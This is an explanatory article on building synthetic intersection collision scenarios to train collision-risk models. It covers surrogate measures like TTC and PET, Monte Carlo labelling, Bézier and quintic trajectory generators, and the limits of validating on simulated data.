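# Synthetic intersection scenarios for training collision-risk models

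## Collision risk at intersections and why it is learned from simulation

A collision-risk model is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes a traffic scene and returns how likely a collision is within a set time. Engineers want such models for driver-warning systems and for automated vehicles, which have to judge whether to go or wait. Intersections are an obvious place to use them because road users cross each other's paths there. Simon, Page and colleagues report in *Identification of the Most Frequent Accident Scenarios at Junctions* that 30% of injury accidents in France, 42% in Germany and 61% in the United Kingdom happen at junctions. Junctions account for a smaller share of road deaths, at 16%, 21% and 36% respectively.

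Collisions are the most important examples for training a neural network to predict collision risk, but recorded driving contains very few of them. Many researchers therefore use simulation, where a scenario generator (a program that draws random values for where and how vehicles move) can produce as many collisions as they need. It is harder to determine whether a model trained on simulated collisions works well on real roads.

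### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a car is about to turn left across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right, and a second car is approaching from the opposite direction to go straight on. The risk model's input is a list of numbers giving the position, speed and direction of each car, and perhaps the state of the traffic light or the layout of the lanes. *PRISMA* (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023) calls this list x and a collision C. The model estimates P(C|x), the probability of a collision given the scene. An output of 0.001 means that if the same scene came up a thousand times, one of them on average would end in a collision.

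The scene does not settle the outcome, because x says nothing about what the drivers will do next. The oncoming driver may brake or may be looking at a phone. De Gelder and colleagues collect these unknowns in a second list, y, which describes how the next few seconds unfold, and average over it:

$$P(C|x) = \int P(C|x,y)\,p(y|x)\,dy$$

The term p(y|x) is the probability of each future y given the scene x, and P(C|x,y) is the probability of a collision in that future. If y fully specifies the movement of both cars, P(C|x,y) is either 0 or 1, and the risk is the total probability of the futures in which the cars collide. Nearly every dispute about simulated training data is about p(y|x), because someone has to specify how drivers behave.

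The meaning of a collision-risk estimate depends on its time horizon and on whether it accounts for severity. Chinea and Parent (2007), in *Risk Assessment Algorithms Based on Recursive Neural Networks*, look 1.5 seconds ahead at an intersection, a horizon chosen with human reaction time in mind. Wulfe, Hartong-Redden and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*, look 10 to 20 seconds ahead on a highway, so an output of 0.01 describes a quite different danger there. Wulfe and colleagues quote a definition of risk that covers both the likelihood and the severity of damage, but they estimate only the likelihood, so a scrape at walking pace counts as much as a fatal crash. Most work on simulated intersections also leaves out severity.

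### The accidents that INTERSAFE singled out

A left turn against oncoming traffic is the running example because it is prominent in accident statistics. INTERSAFE, a European project on intersection safety that ran from February 2004 to January 2007, used accident data from France, Germany and Great Britain to identify which situations a warning system should handle first. Rössler, Fuerstenberg and Lages (2006), in *Intersection Safety*, report that two types stood out in the reconstructed French and German accidents. Either a car turning left collides with an oncoming vehicle, or a car turning into a road or driving straight across it collides with a vehicle travelling along that road. The team added accidents at traffic lights, where the typical fault is running a red light.

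Those three types cover about 60% to 72% of all intersection accidents. For the same project, Simon and colleagues made a finer breakdown into five situations, which cover 60% to 70% of injury accidents at junctions. In four of the five, a car pulls out of a side road into the path of a car with right of way, and the fifth is the left turn against oncoming traffic. So a scenario generator that produces only INTERSAFE's types leaves out between a quarter and two fifths of intersection accidents. Rössler and colleagues wrote that further study was needed on how far their selection covers other, comparable accidents.

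### Time-to-collision and post-encroachment time

Traffic engineers have long measured danger with surrogate safety measures, which are simple quantities that stand in for collision risk and can be computed from ordinary traffic. The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. Hayward introduced it in 1972, and it is still the most used measure of its kind, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

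Suppose an oncoming car is 45 metres from the patch of road where its path crosses that of a turning car, and is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). It reaches the patch in 45 / 15 = 3.0 seconds. The turning car is moving at 3 metres per second. Its nose is 3 metres short of the patch, the patch is 3 metres deep and the car is 4.5 metres long, so it must travel 10.5 metres to clear the patch, which takes 3.5 seconds. The turning car will still be in the patch when the oncoming car arrives, so the time to collision (TTC) is 3.0 seconds.

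If the turning car rolls at 5 metres per second, it clears the shared patch after 10.5 / 5 = 2.1 seconds and there is no collision. The TTC is then infinite by the formal definition in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures. Post-encroachment time (PET) still measures how close the vehicles came to colliding. It is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch and the other reaching it, here 3.0 − 2.1 = 0.9 seconds. A National Academies Press report uses PET for this manoeuvre, the left turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle.

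Neither PET nor TTC is a risk model. PET is based on when each car actually entered and left the patch, so an analyst can compute it only afterwards, too late for a warning. TTC is available in real time but assumes constant speed, which is a poor assumption at an intersection. If the turning car is standing still, its TTC is infinite until the driver pulls out. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* describes the validity of TTC as greatly reduced at intersections under most motion models. Researchers also compute TTC in different ways. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) divides the later vehicle's distance from the conflict point by its speed. By that formula, both versions of the left turn above have a TTC of 3.0 seconds, even though one is harmless.

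### How rare collisions are

A National Academies Press report gives the definitions of a crash and a near-crash from the 100-car study, which recorded ordinary drivers in instrumented cars. A crash is any contact with a moving or fixed object, at any speed, that measurably transfers or dissipates kinetic energy, so even a tyre hitting a kerb can count. A near-crash is a situation that requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre, by the study car or another vehicle, to avoid a crash.

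Wulfe and colleagues give the US collision rate as about two per million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) lists 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion vehicle miles, a similar rate of 1.9 per million miles. The National Safety Council includes crashes not reported to the police and puts the total for the same year at 13.1 million, about four per million miles.

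SHRP 2, a US study that fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors, shows how few crashes real driving data contains. Its data file covers about 35 million vehicle miles, according to the project summary *Overview*. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports that a team ran a dozen detection algorithms over 5,512,900 trip files, checked the hits by hand, and ended with 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. *SynSHRP2* (2025) tabulates a later selection from the same study, with 1,340 crashes and 5,191 near-crashes. Of those crashes, 581 are low-risk tyre strikes and only 210 are serious enough for a police report or worse. Turns across another vehicle's path account for 233 of the crashes and near-crashes. If crashes are as common among them as in the whole set, about one in five, then 35 million miles of driving yielded fewer than fifty crashes of the kind in the running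 example, even counting minor bumps.

The direct way to train a risk model would be supervised learning, in which the network sees many recorded scenes, each labeled 1 if a collision followed and 0 if none did, and is adjusted until its outputs match the labels. Because so few scenes end in a collision, a network that returns zero for every scene is almost always right, but it is useless for predicting risk. The few collisions available also have to cover a very large range of situations. Wulfe and colleagues simulated 70,000 vehicle trajectories a hundred times each and found that the further ahead one tries to predict, the more the outcome depends on driver behavior, such as attentiveness and aggressiveness. A model has to learn the combined effect of these traits across all nearby vehicles, and fifty crashes are too few for that.

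Chance also hides risk in real recordings, because each scene happens only once. If the true risk of a particular left turn is 1 in 1,000, the recording will almost certainly be labelled 0, the same as a turn with no risk. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Simulating the Unseen* using Fisher information, a measure of how much each observation narrows down an estimate, and conclude that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient.

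Models can instead be trained on events that are more common than collisions, such as near-crashes or low TTC values. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) similarly judged road designs by counting narrowly averted collisions instead of crashes. Near-crashes give a larger sample, but *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024) points out that they are hard to define and that their severity is hard to rate because there is no impact to measure. Wulfe and colleagues note that the approach also assumes that the substitute events correlate with collisions and capture most of the ways in which collisions happen. Li and colleagues doubt the first assumption except at very low TTC values, because many encounters with a TTC under 1.5 seconds end safely and there is no agreed threshold for danger. A model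 that predicts low TTC well may therefore not predict crashes well.

### Estimating risk by running the scene many times

Simulation gets round the fact that a real scene happens once. In Monte Carlo risk estimation, the researcher fixes a scene and lets a simulator play it forward n times. In each run the simulator draws the unknowns afresh: how fast the turning car accelerates, whether the oncoming driver notices, how hard that driver brakes. A run scores 1 if the cars collide within the horizon and 0 if they do not. The estimated risk is the share of runs that collide:

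$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i$$

where Y_i is the score of run i. Wulfe and colleagues estimate risk this way, and their simulator is free to use almost any model of driver behaviour, since the method only needs to run it. Other generators skip the driver model and draw whole trajectories from rough checkpoints along each route with random error added.

The estimate has a sampling error, which follows from the binomial distribution, the same one that governs coin tosses. For a true risk p and n independent runs, the standard error is

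$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the true risk of the left turn is 1 in 1,000. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 0.0032, more than three times the risk itself. Estimates from 100 runs can only be multiples of 0.01, so none can equal the true risk. About nine batches in ten will contain no collisions and give an estimate of zero, and the rest will give at least 0.01, ten times the true risk. With 100,000 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.0001, a tenth of the risk. A batch of that size will have 100 collisions on average, and usually between 80 and 120. As a rule of thumb, a standard error of 10% of the risk takes about 100 collisions, however small the risk, so estimating a risk of 1 in a million that precisely takes 100 million runs.

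Estimating collision risk by simulating a scene many times is far too slow for a car on the road. Researchers therefore run the simulations beforehand, label each scene with its estimated collision risk, and train a network on these labels to estimate the risk of a new scene immediately. The labels need not all be precise, because a network trained on many similar scenes can average out much of the noise. Wulfe and colleagues used 100 runs per scene in some of their experiments. They also drew dangerous scenes more often than would occur naturally, to get more collisions for the same computing time.

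More runs reduce only the sampling error. If the simulated oncoming driver never brakes, 100,000 runs will give a very precise estimate of the collision risk for that behavior, and the network will learn that estimate even though real drivers do brake.

### Where the scenes should come from

Researchers disagree about how much real data is needed to train collision-risk models. Chinea and Parent consider hand-specified scenes sufficient for training. In their approach, an engineer picks the accident types, writes down plausible routes and adds random error, though they grant that only real data could strictly validate the result. Wulfe and colleagues and de Gelder and colleagues would estimate the scenes, or how they develop, from recorded traffic, and others would add crash records. A third camp would drop simulated collisions and learn risk from real driving alone, as is done for GSSM,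 a safety measure learned from recordings of everyday traffic. The three camps disagree about whether simulated vehicles move and react like real ones, whether the training scenes leave out what a real car's sensors would fail to see, and whether a model trained in simulation predicts any better on real data.

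## Building a simulated crossing from checkpoints and random noise

Chinea and Parent, of the French public computer science institute INRIA, described their generator in little more than two paragraphs. The generator lays out an intersection, places checkpoints (rough points on each car's planned route) with random errors, and draws smooth curves from them. It then shifts the two cars' movements in time relative to each other and checks for collisions. They used half of the resulting 4,000 scenes to train a neural network and the other half to validate it. They left much unspecified, so anyone rebuilding the generator has to make several choices themselves.

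### The intersection and the two cars

The map is a cross-shaped intersection with the coordinate origin at its centre. It has "two driving ways" with two 3-metre lanes each, and cars approach under a limit of 80 km/h. The paper gives the area as a square of "100m²", which cannot be right, because that square would be only 10 metres on a side. A road with two lanes in each direction would be 12 metres wide and would not fit. A road with one lane in each direction would be 6 metres wide, leaving only 2 metres of approach on every side. A car at the speed limit, 22.2 metres per second, would cross the whole scene in 0.45 seconds. Chinea and Parent presumably meant a square 100 metres on each side, which the same car would cross in 4.5 seconds.

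The simulation includes only a host vehicle, which carries the sensors and has to judge the risk, and one remote vehicle. The generator covers left turns against oncoming traffic and accidents at traffic lights, two of INTERSAFE's three accident types.

### Checkpoints and their errors

For a car that goes straight on, Chinea and Parent suggest three checkpoints: the centre of the lane before the intersection, the centre of the lane after it, and an exit point. For a left turn, a natural choice is one point in the approach lane, one inside the junction where the centre lines of the approach and exit lanes meet, and one in the exit lane. Each checkpoint has a position, a speed and a direction, each with its own error. The generator draws speed from a gamma distribution, position from a triangular one and direction from a normal one.

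The paper gives no reasons for these choices, but they are easy to infer. A gamma distribution produces only positive values and has a longer tail on the high side, which suits speeds. With shape k and scale θ, its mean is kθ and its variance is kθ². For oncoming cars with a mean speed of 12 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2, k is 36 and θ is one third. A triangular distribution is defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values, and produces nothing outside that range. A car 1.8 metres wide has 0.6 metres to spare on each side of a 3-metre lane, so a triangle from −0.6 to +0.6 metres around the lane's centre keeps every checkpoint car in its lane. A normal distribution is symmetric and unbounded. With a standard deviation of 2 degrees, a typical error in direction moves a car sideways by about 0.4 metres over 12 metres of road.

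Those parameter values are illustrations, since Chinea and Parent publish none. They also don't say how many curves they drew, how far they shifted them or how large the cars are. The parameters fully determine p(y|x), the probability of each possible future given the scene, so two teams could both follow the paper faithfully and train their networks on quite different simulated drivers.

### From checkpoints to a curve

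Chinea and Parent build the trajectories from what they call Bézier polynomials. A Bézier curve is a weighted average of a few control points, with weights that change as a parameter t runs from 0 to 1. For three control points P₀, P₁ and P₂ the formula is

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2 P_0 + 2t(1-t) P_1 + t^2 P_2$$

and for n + 1 points it is

$$B(t) = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{n}{i} t^i (1-t)^{n-i} P_i$$

where n is the degree of the curve. The paper does not give the degree. Three checkpoints suggest a degree of 2, the simplest reading and the one used in the example below.

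The curve begins at its first control point and ends at its last, but as *DeepRacing* (2020) notes, it need not pass through the ones in between. The weights on the control points are never negative and always add up to one (*Motion Planning around Obstacles with Convex Optimization*, 2022), so the curve could reach P₁ only when P₁ had all the weight. With three points, the weight of P₁ peaks at one half, when t is one half, and the two end points have a quarter each. The curve therefore bends towards the middle checkpoint without reaching it.

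Each point on the curve is a weighted average of the checkpoints, so the whole curve stays inside the triangle P₀P₁P₂, and bounded errors in the checkpoints cannot send a car far off course. The averaging also reduces the noise. If each checkpoint has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error at the halfway point of the curve has standard deviation σ√(1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16), or about 0.61σ. The paths of simulated cars therefore vary less in the middle of the junction, where the collisions happen, than at the edges.

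It is also unclear how the direction drawn from the normal distribution is used. A curve with three control points leaves P₀ heading straight for P₁ and arrives at P₂ from the direction of P₁, so the control points already fix its directions and the drawn direction has no effect. With a cubic curve, which has four control points, the generator could place the two inner points some distance along the directions drawn at the start and the end. *Integrated Decision and Control at Multi-Lane Intersections with Mixed Traffic Flow* (2021) uses cubic curves for paths through an intersection, with control points on the extended centre lines of the lanes. It is unknown whether Chinea and Parent did something similar.

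### A left turn worked through

The following numbers are illustrative. Take the narrower reading of the map, with one 3-metre lane in each direction, and let traffic drive on the right. The host comes from the south and turns left to the west. Its control points, in metres, are (1.5, −12) in the approach lane, (1.5, 1.5) inside the junction and (−12, 1.5) in the exit lane. Put into the formula, they give

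$$x(t) = 1.5 - 13.5\,t^2, \qquad y(t) = 1.5 - 13.5\,(1-t)^2$$

Halfway along, the car is at (−1.9, −1.9), which is 4.8 metres from the middle checkpoint. It cuts the corner, and its centre crosses the middle line of the road 1.5 metres before it enters the junction. For the curve to pass through the centre of the junction at (0, 0), the middle checkpoint would have to be at (5.25, 5.25), and the car would then begin its left turn by steering right.

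The oncoming car drives south along the line x = −1.5. The host reaches that line when 13.5t² = 3, so t is 0.471 and y is about −2.3. This is the conflict point, where the two centre paths cross.

The generator needs speeds to calculate when each car reaches the conflict point, and a Bézier curve doesn't provide them. If the curve parameter t increased evenly with time, the host would slow down by 29% in the middle of the turn because of how the formula spaces its points. The example therefore moves the host along the curve at a constant 5 metres per second. The host travels 10.4 metres to the conflict point and arrives after 2.08 seconds. The oncoming car starts at y = 45 and travels at 12 metres per second, the top of the range that *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (2018) uses for traffic in its simulated left turns. It covers 47.3 metres and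 arrives after 3.94 seconds.

When the host is at the conflict point, the oncoming car is still 1.86 seconds away. *Analysis of Unprotected Intersection Left-Turn Conflicts based on Naturalistic Driving Data* (2017) summarizes each recorded left turn by the same quantity, the time the straight-going vehicle still needs to reach the conflict point when the turning vehicle crosses it.

### The collision detector

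Arrival times of centre points do not settle whether two cars touch, because cars have length and width. Chinea and Parent mention a collision detector without describing it. A standard test treats each car as a rectangle and looks at the pair along several directions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, give the formulas. Along a direction u, a car with half-length a and half-width b reaches out from its centre by

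$$r = a\,|e^x \cdot u| + b\,|e^y \cdot u|$$

where eˣ and eʸ are unit vectors along and across the car. If d is the line between the two centres, the overlap along u is

$$\delta_u = (r_1 + r_2) - |d \cdot u|$$

If this is negative in any direction, the cars do not touch. For two rectangles, it is enough to check four directions, along and across each car. Lu and colleagues describe checking only the two directions of the car under test, which can report a collision when two cars at an angle to each other narrowly miss.

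In a comparison from *CitySim* (2022), a set of vehicle trajectories filmed by drones, treating cars as rectangles rather than centre points identified more critical conflicts at intersections and gave them higher severity ratings.

In the example, both cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. The host's last corner leaves the oncoming car's track at 2.91 seconds, and the oncoming car's front bumper reaches that spot at 3.56 seconds, so the scene is safe by 0.65 seconds.

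### Shifting one car in time

If the oncoming car starts earlier and nothing else changes, both cars follow the same paths at the same speeds, and the host still reaches the conflict point at 2.08 seconds.

| Oncoming car starts earlier by | It reaches the conflict point at | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.94 s | safe |
| 0.5 s | 3.44 s | safe |
| 1.0 s | 2.94 s | collision |
| 2.0 s | 1.94 s | collision |
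| 3.0 s | 0.94 s | collision |
| 3.5 s | 0.44 s | safe |

Any shift between 0.65 and 3.29 seconds changes the label from safe to collision. The lower limit is the spare time in the unshifted scene. For shifts of 3.29 seconds or more, the oncoming car is through before the host's nose enters its lane. At a shift of 1.0 second, the two cars' centres pass the conflict point 0.86 seconds apart, but the cars still collide. Their rectangles overlap 2.7 seconds into the scene, by 0.91 metres across the oncoming car's lane and by more in the other three directions.

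Noise can change the label without any shift. Suppose one random draw moves the host's control points to (1.8, −12), (1.2, 1.9) and (−12, 1.2), all within the 0.6 metres of leeway, and puts the oncoming car on the line x = −1.3. The host now turns at 4.4 metres per second instead of 5, and the oncoming car drives at 13.5 instead of 12. The conflict point hardly moves, from y = −2.3 to y = −2.4, and the host arrives there at 2.33 seconds and the oncoming car at 3.51. But the host now takes until 3.28 seconds to clear the lane, and the oncoming car's bumper is there at 3.18. The unshifted scene is now a collision, and the cars still collide if the oncoming car starts up to 2.75 seconds earlier or 0.11 seconds later. Most of the change comes from the speeds and little from the shape of the curve, so in a scene like this the gamma distribution, for which Chinea and Parent gave no parameters,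 affects the collision rate more than the triangular one.

In the noisy draw the two rectangles overlap for only about 0.1 seconds, and Chinea and Parent sample their simulations every 200 milliseconds. A detector that checks only the sampled instants will catch such a short overlap about half the time, depending on where the samples fall. At the speed limit a car covers 4.4 metres between two samples, about its own length. A careful rebuild would check for collisions on a finer time grid than the one used for the network's input.

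At this stage, the 1.5-second risk window limits each training scene to seven 200-millisecond steps of the sequence. If the window also serves as the horizon for the label, the label depends as much on when the scene is taken as on the trajectories. With a shift of 1.0 second, the cars in the example first touch at 2.58 seconds. A snapshot at 1.0 seconds is then labeled safe, because the crash is 1.58 seconds away, while a snapshot at 1.2 seconds is labeled dangerous.

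Chinea and Parent compute the label with what they call a teacher function, a weighted sum of two terms that ranges from 0 to 1. One term checks for broken rules, such as speeding or driving the wrong way, and the other for a collision between the two vehicles. They do not publish the weights. Collisions get a target of 1, and a scene with a speeding car but no collision can get a value between 0 and 1, so the target is a danger score rather than the probability P(C|x) from the previous section. A network trained on it can still learn something like a probability for the collision term, because the noise leads scenes with similar snapshots to different outcomes.

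### Many scenes from few curves

Time-shifting lets the generator build many scenes from a few trajectories. If it draws N trajectories for the host and N for the remote vehicle, it can pair every host trajectory with every remote one and run each pair at K different time shifts, which gives N × N × K scenes. With 100 trajectories per car and 20 shifts, that makes 200,000 scenes. Chinea and Parent's 4,000 scenes could have come from 20 trajectories per car and 10 shifts, though they do not say how they arrived at that number.

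The same paths and speeds appear in safe scenes and in collisions, so the network cannot learn to recognise a dangerous curve and has to learn the timing. Shifting the timing also lets the engineer choose the share of collisions. In the noise-free example, shifts spread evenly over a 10-second range that includes the whole collision range give 26% collisions, and a 4-second range gives 66%. Of the 2,000 scenes that Chinea and Parent set aside for validation, 1,138 (57%) were collisions, a far higher share than on any real road.

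The 200,000 scenes are worth much less than 200,000 independent ones, however. For a fixed shift, the variance of the collision share over all N × N pairs is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{N}$$

where σ_A measures how much the collision share differs from one host curve to the next, and σ_B does the same for the remote vehicle. The denominator is N and not N². Suppose half of all pairs collide and both σ's are 0.3. With 100 curves per car, the standard error is then 0.042, against 0.005 for 10,000 independent pairs. If none of the 100 host curves contains a hesitant driver who stops halfway, none of the 200,000 scenes does either.

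Shifting a car's movement in time is valid only because the two cars don't react to each other. In real traffic, an oncoming driver who arrives a second earlier may brake, and the recorded or simulated movement would then no longer fit.

Engineers can also do the pairing with recorded traffic. Lu and colleagues took cars that were changing lanes in highD, a set of vehicle trajectories from German motorways, and matched each with vehicles that had been close to the same spot at any time in the recording. For collisions with a vehicle ahead, they required that vehicle to be slower. This gave them 7,000 risky states for each of three crash types: front impact, left sideswipe and right sideswipe. The paths come from real drivers, so checkpoints and Bézier curves aren't needed, but the encounters never took place. For intersections, they instead ran a learned model of road users' movements until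 collisions happened, again collecting 7,000 per type.

### Starting from the collision

Sliding two trajectories against each other finds collisions by search. More recent generators start from a chosen collision and work out how a vehicle could have got there. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its data set, COLLIDE, contains 8,586 collisions built from collision-free scenes in nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives.

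The pipeline cuts the 20-second recordings into clips of 4.5 to 9 seconds and sets a possible collision point every half second. At each point, it takes the position of the car carrying the sensors from the recording and places a second car next to it, positioned for the chosen type of collision. The types are rear-end, lane change, opposite direction, junction crossing and left turn across path. The pipeline distinguishes them mainly by the angle between the cars at impact, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. Left turns across path and junction crossings both have an angle of about 90 degrees, so the pipeline also checks whether the cars entered the intersection from opposite directions, as they do in a left turn across path.

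The attacker is a vehicle already moving in the recorded scene. The pipeline replaces its recorded future with a smooth trajectory that starts at its real position and ends at the collision. If the new trajectory runs off the road or hits somebody else on the way, the pipeline discards the scene. Chen and colleagues do not report how many scenes this removes. The remaining scenes probably overrepresent wide roads and light traffic, which make the check easier to pass.

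Unlike in the 2007 recipe, the start of the scene and the surroundings are real, and only the attacker's last seconds are synthetic. Variety comes from the recordings, the choice of collision point and small changes in the angle of impact, rather than from random errors on checkpoints. Chen and colleagues wanted collisions to test and tune driving software, so every scene they keep ends in one. A risk model also needs safe scenes, which time-shifting produces as a by-product. Using the untouched recordings as the safe scenes would be risky, because the network might learn to tell computed trajectories from driven ones.

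### Bézier curves and quintic polynomials

The smooth trajectory in COLLIDE is a quintic polynomial, a function of time with six coefficients for each coordinate:

$$x(t) = a_0 + a_1 t + a_2 t^2 + a_3 t^3 + a_4 t^4 + a_5 t^5$$

Six coefficients can satisfy six conditions. *Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses position, speed and acceleration at the start and at the end, for x and y separately. *SVM Enhanced Frenet Frame Planner For Safe Navigation Amidst Moving Agents* (2019) writes the same conditions as a small matrix equation. If both end accelerations are zero, the solution over a duration T is

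$$x = x_0 + v_0 T s + (10D - 4E)s^3 + (7E - 15D)s^4 + (6D - 3E)s^5$$

with s = t/T, D = x₁ − x₀ − v₀T and E = (v₁ − v₀)T, where x₀, v₀ and x₁, v₁ are position and speed at the start and the end. The usual reason for choosing a quintic is comfort. Among all movements that meet the same end conditions, it has the smallest total squared jerk, jerk being the rate at which acceleration changes. *A Nonlinear Constrained Optimization Framework for Comfortable and Customizable Motion Planning* (2013) chooses it for that reason.

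For the left turn above, with a speed of 5 metres per second at both ends and the same total time of 4.38 seconds, the quintic nearly matches the Bézier curve. Its halfway point is (−1.83, −1.83), 7 centimetres from the Bézier curve's, and its speed there is 5.07 metres per second. The choice of curve makes little difference to where collisions happen in a turn like this.

A Bézier curve used as a path fixes only the shape, so the generator can apply any speed profile to it. This suits a recipe that draws speeds separately from positions. However, the three-point curve in the example begins with a radius of 27 metres right after a straight road, so the steering would have to jump and the sideways acceleration would go instantly from zero to 0.9 metres per second squared. The quintic avoids this jump because it starts with zero acceleration.

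A quintic sets the car's path and timing together, so changing the duration also changes the path. If the same left turn has to take 9 seconds, the longest time to collision in COLLIDE, and still begin and end at 5 metres per second, the car first drifts half a metre to the right of its lane's centre, then slows to 0.9 metres per second in the middle of the junction. This trajectory meets all six conditions but doesn't look like ordinary driving. A Bézier curve always stays within the convex hull of its control points, and *Spatio-temporal Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Trapezoidal Prism Corridors* (2022) applies the same guarantee to speed. The derivative of a Bézier curve of degree n is another Bézier curve, with control points n(Pᵢ₊₁ − Pᵢ), so a planner that uses the curve's parameter as time can limit speeds by limiting those points.

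A Bézier curve of degree 5 is a quintic polynomial written with different coefficients, and if its parameter stands for time, it can describe exactly the same movements. In practice, the choice between them depends on which quantities the engineer wants to set by hand. Checkpoints scattered along a route translate easily into control points, while a collision at a given place and time translates more easily into end conditions.

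### Choosing the collision with a learned model

COLLIDE sets the collision point by fixed rules, but Chen and colleagues also trained a network on the data set to choose it for new scenes. The network takes the scene, the desired type of collision and the desired time until it happens, and returns a "collision pattern" of four values: two coordinates for the attacker's position relative to the other car, its relative heading, and which vehicle is the attacker. A quintic then generates the movement. On average, 81% of the resulting trajectories hit the other car, against 25% for the best of three models that predict the attacker's path step by step. For left turns across path, the figures were 90% and 15%. Small errors add up in step-by-step prediction, and after several seconds the attacker misses. Fixing the end point first avoids this, though the network still has to predict where the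 other car will be, and in one version its prediction was off by 3.1 metres on average. The pattern does not include the speed at impact, so it does not determine how severe the collision is.

*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) shows how much the choice of collision matters. Its program adds a new car to a recorded scene, already touching the target car, and a learned model then generates the new car's movement backwards in time. To choose the place and time of contact, the program estimates from recorded traffic where a car is likely to be and how fast it would be going, and it prefers moments when many different speeds are plausible. The inserted car left the road in 10.2% of the trajectories. For Adv-BMT, an earlier method that also works backwards but places the car at random relative to the target, the rate was 62.3%. When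 Kim and Choi kept their own movement model but placed the car at random, the rate was 51.8%. When they kept their placement and used Adv-BMT's movement model, it was 19.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing a sensible collision, and less came from the movement model.

*CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the desired collision with equations that the generated movement must satisfy. A model that has learned ordinary driving turns random noise into a sequence of accelerations and steering movements. At every step, the program corrects the sequence so that it leads to a chosen contact point, angle and severity. Up to 46.4% of the scenes ended in a collision on nuScenes, and up to 83.1% on nuPlan, another set of recorded drives. The rates stay below 100% although the equations hold for the planned movement, presumably because the car under test drives itself in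 these simulations and can avoid the collision.

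## The case for scenes specified by hand

Any of the generators above can produce thousands of collisions. Some engineers conclude that training a risk model requires no crash records or recorded traffic, only a designer who knows what a collision is. This position is stronger than it may look.

In the formula for P(C|x), only p(y|x), the probability of each possible future, depends on how people drive. The rest is geometry, which the designer knows. Drivers also cannot do much to change where their cars will be within the next second or two. Take an oncoming car at 12 metres per second whose driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. After 1.5 seconds it is only 0.9 metres behind where it would have been without braking. After 4 seconds it is 26 metres behind. In the 1.5-second window that Chinea and Parent chose, not knowing how drivers will behave therefore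 does little harm in many scenes. It does more when the turning car is waiting at the edge of the oncoming lane. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, that car moves 2.25 metres in 1.5 seconds, enough to put its front end in the oncoming car's path, and the designer has to guess whether the driver will go.

The program also labels simulated collisions automatically by detecting when two rectangles overlap, so nobody has to judge them from video. Chinea and Parent's validation scenes alone contained 1,138 collisions, nearly as many as the 1,340 crashes tabulated from SHRP 2's 35 million miles.

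The most ambitious part of the argument is that hand-specified scenes can prepare a network for situations the designer did not think of. Chinea and Parent rely on a property they call "recognition without definition", by which a neural network can recognise patterns that nobody could write down as a rule. The danger of a left turn depends on how the distances, speeds and directions of two cars relate. A network that has learned this relation from a few thousand examples should also recognise it at speeds and angles that none of the examples contained. The designer would then have to list the types of accident, but not every individual accident.

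### The 2007 network

The number of road users changes from scene to scene and the relations between them matter, so a fixed list of numbers suits an intersection badly. Chinea and Parent therefore encoded each scene as a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. The top node is the host vehicle. Arrows lead from it to the objects its sensors detect and to the host itself, and the node numbers follow the order of events. With a single remote vehicle, as in the experiment, at most two arrows leave any node.

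Each node carries the road user's position, speed and direction, a code for the zone it is in, and three yes-or-no flags for broken rules: driving the wrong way, possibly running a red light, and speeding. The zones are rings around the centre of the intersection, and the code also depends on whether the road user is moving towards the centre or away from it. A car that crosses the intersection passes through five states, which Chinea and Parent write in three bits:

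| State | Code |
|---|---|
| Entering the intersection | 001 |
| Approaching the danger zone | 011 |
| In the danger zone | 010 |
| Leaving the danger zone | 110 |
| Leaving the intersection | 111 |

Only one bit changes from each state to the next, so that the network receives similar inputs for similar situations. A flaw in the scheme is that "approaching the danger zone" and "leaving the intersection" also differ by a single bit, despite having nearly opposite meanings. A sixth code, 100, marks anything off the road, such as a pedestrian on the pavement.

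A recursive neural network processes the graph from the bottom up, applying the same small network at every node to combine the node's own information with the results from the nodes below it. Another small network then turns the result at the top into a number between 0 and 1. Because every node uses the same weights, the graph can have any number of levels. Chinea and Parent trained two versions, one with 23 neurons to carry the state from node to node and one with 20, each for 500 passes over 2,000 scenes.

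The teacher function that sets the network's targets counts both broken rules and collisions. The network receives the flags for broken rules as input and can simply copy them, so collisions are the only part of the target it has to predict.

Chinea and Parent scored the networks by rounding outputs and targets to "risk" or "no risk" at 0.5. The larger network scored 97.9% overall and 99.4% on collision scenes, and the smaller one 94.2% and 100%. They concluded that the model could recognise completely new dangerous situations. But the validation scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, with the same two accident types, intersection and probability distributions. If the generator paired a small set of curves at many time shifts, as its description suggests, a validation scene could also have the same two curves as a training scene and differ only by a fraction of a second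 in timing.

Chinea and Parent said their result indicated potential but still needed strict validation on real data. They also wanted a model that outperforms the teacher function it learns from, and conceded that simulated data cannot produce one for a real industrial application. Their next step was to put the method into a test vehicle.

### Scenes unlike the training scenes

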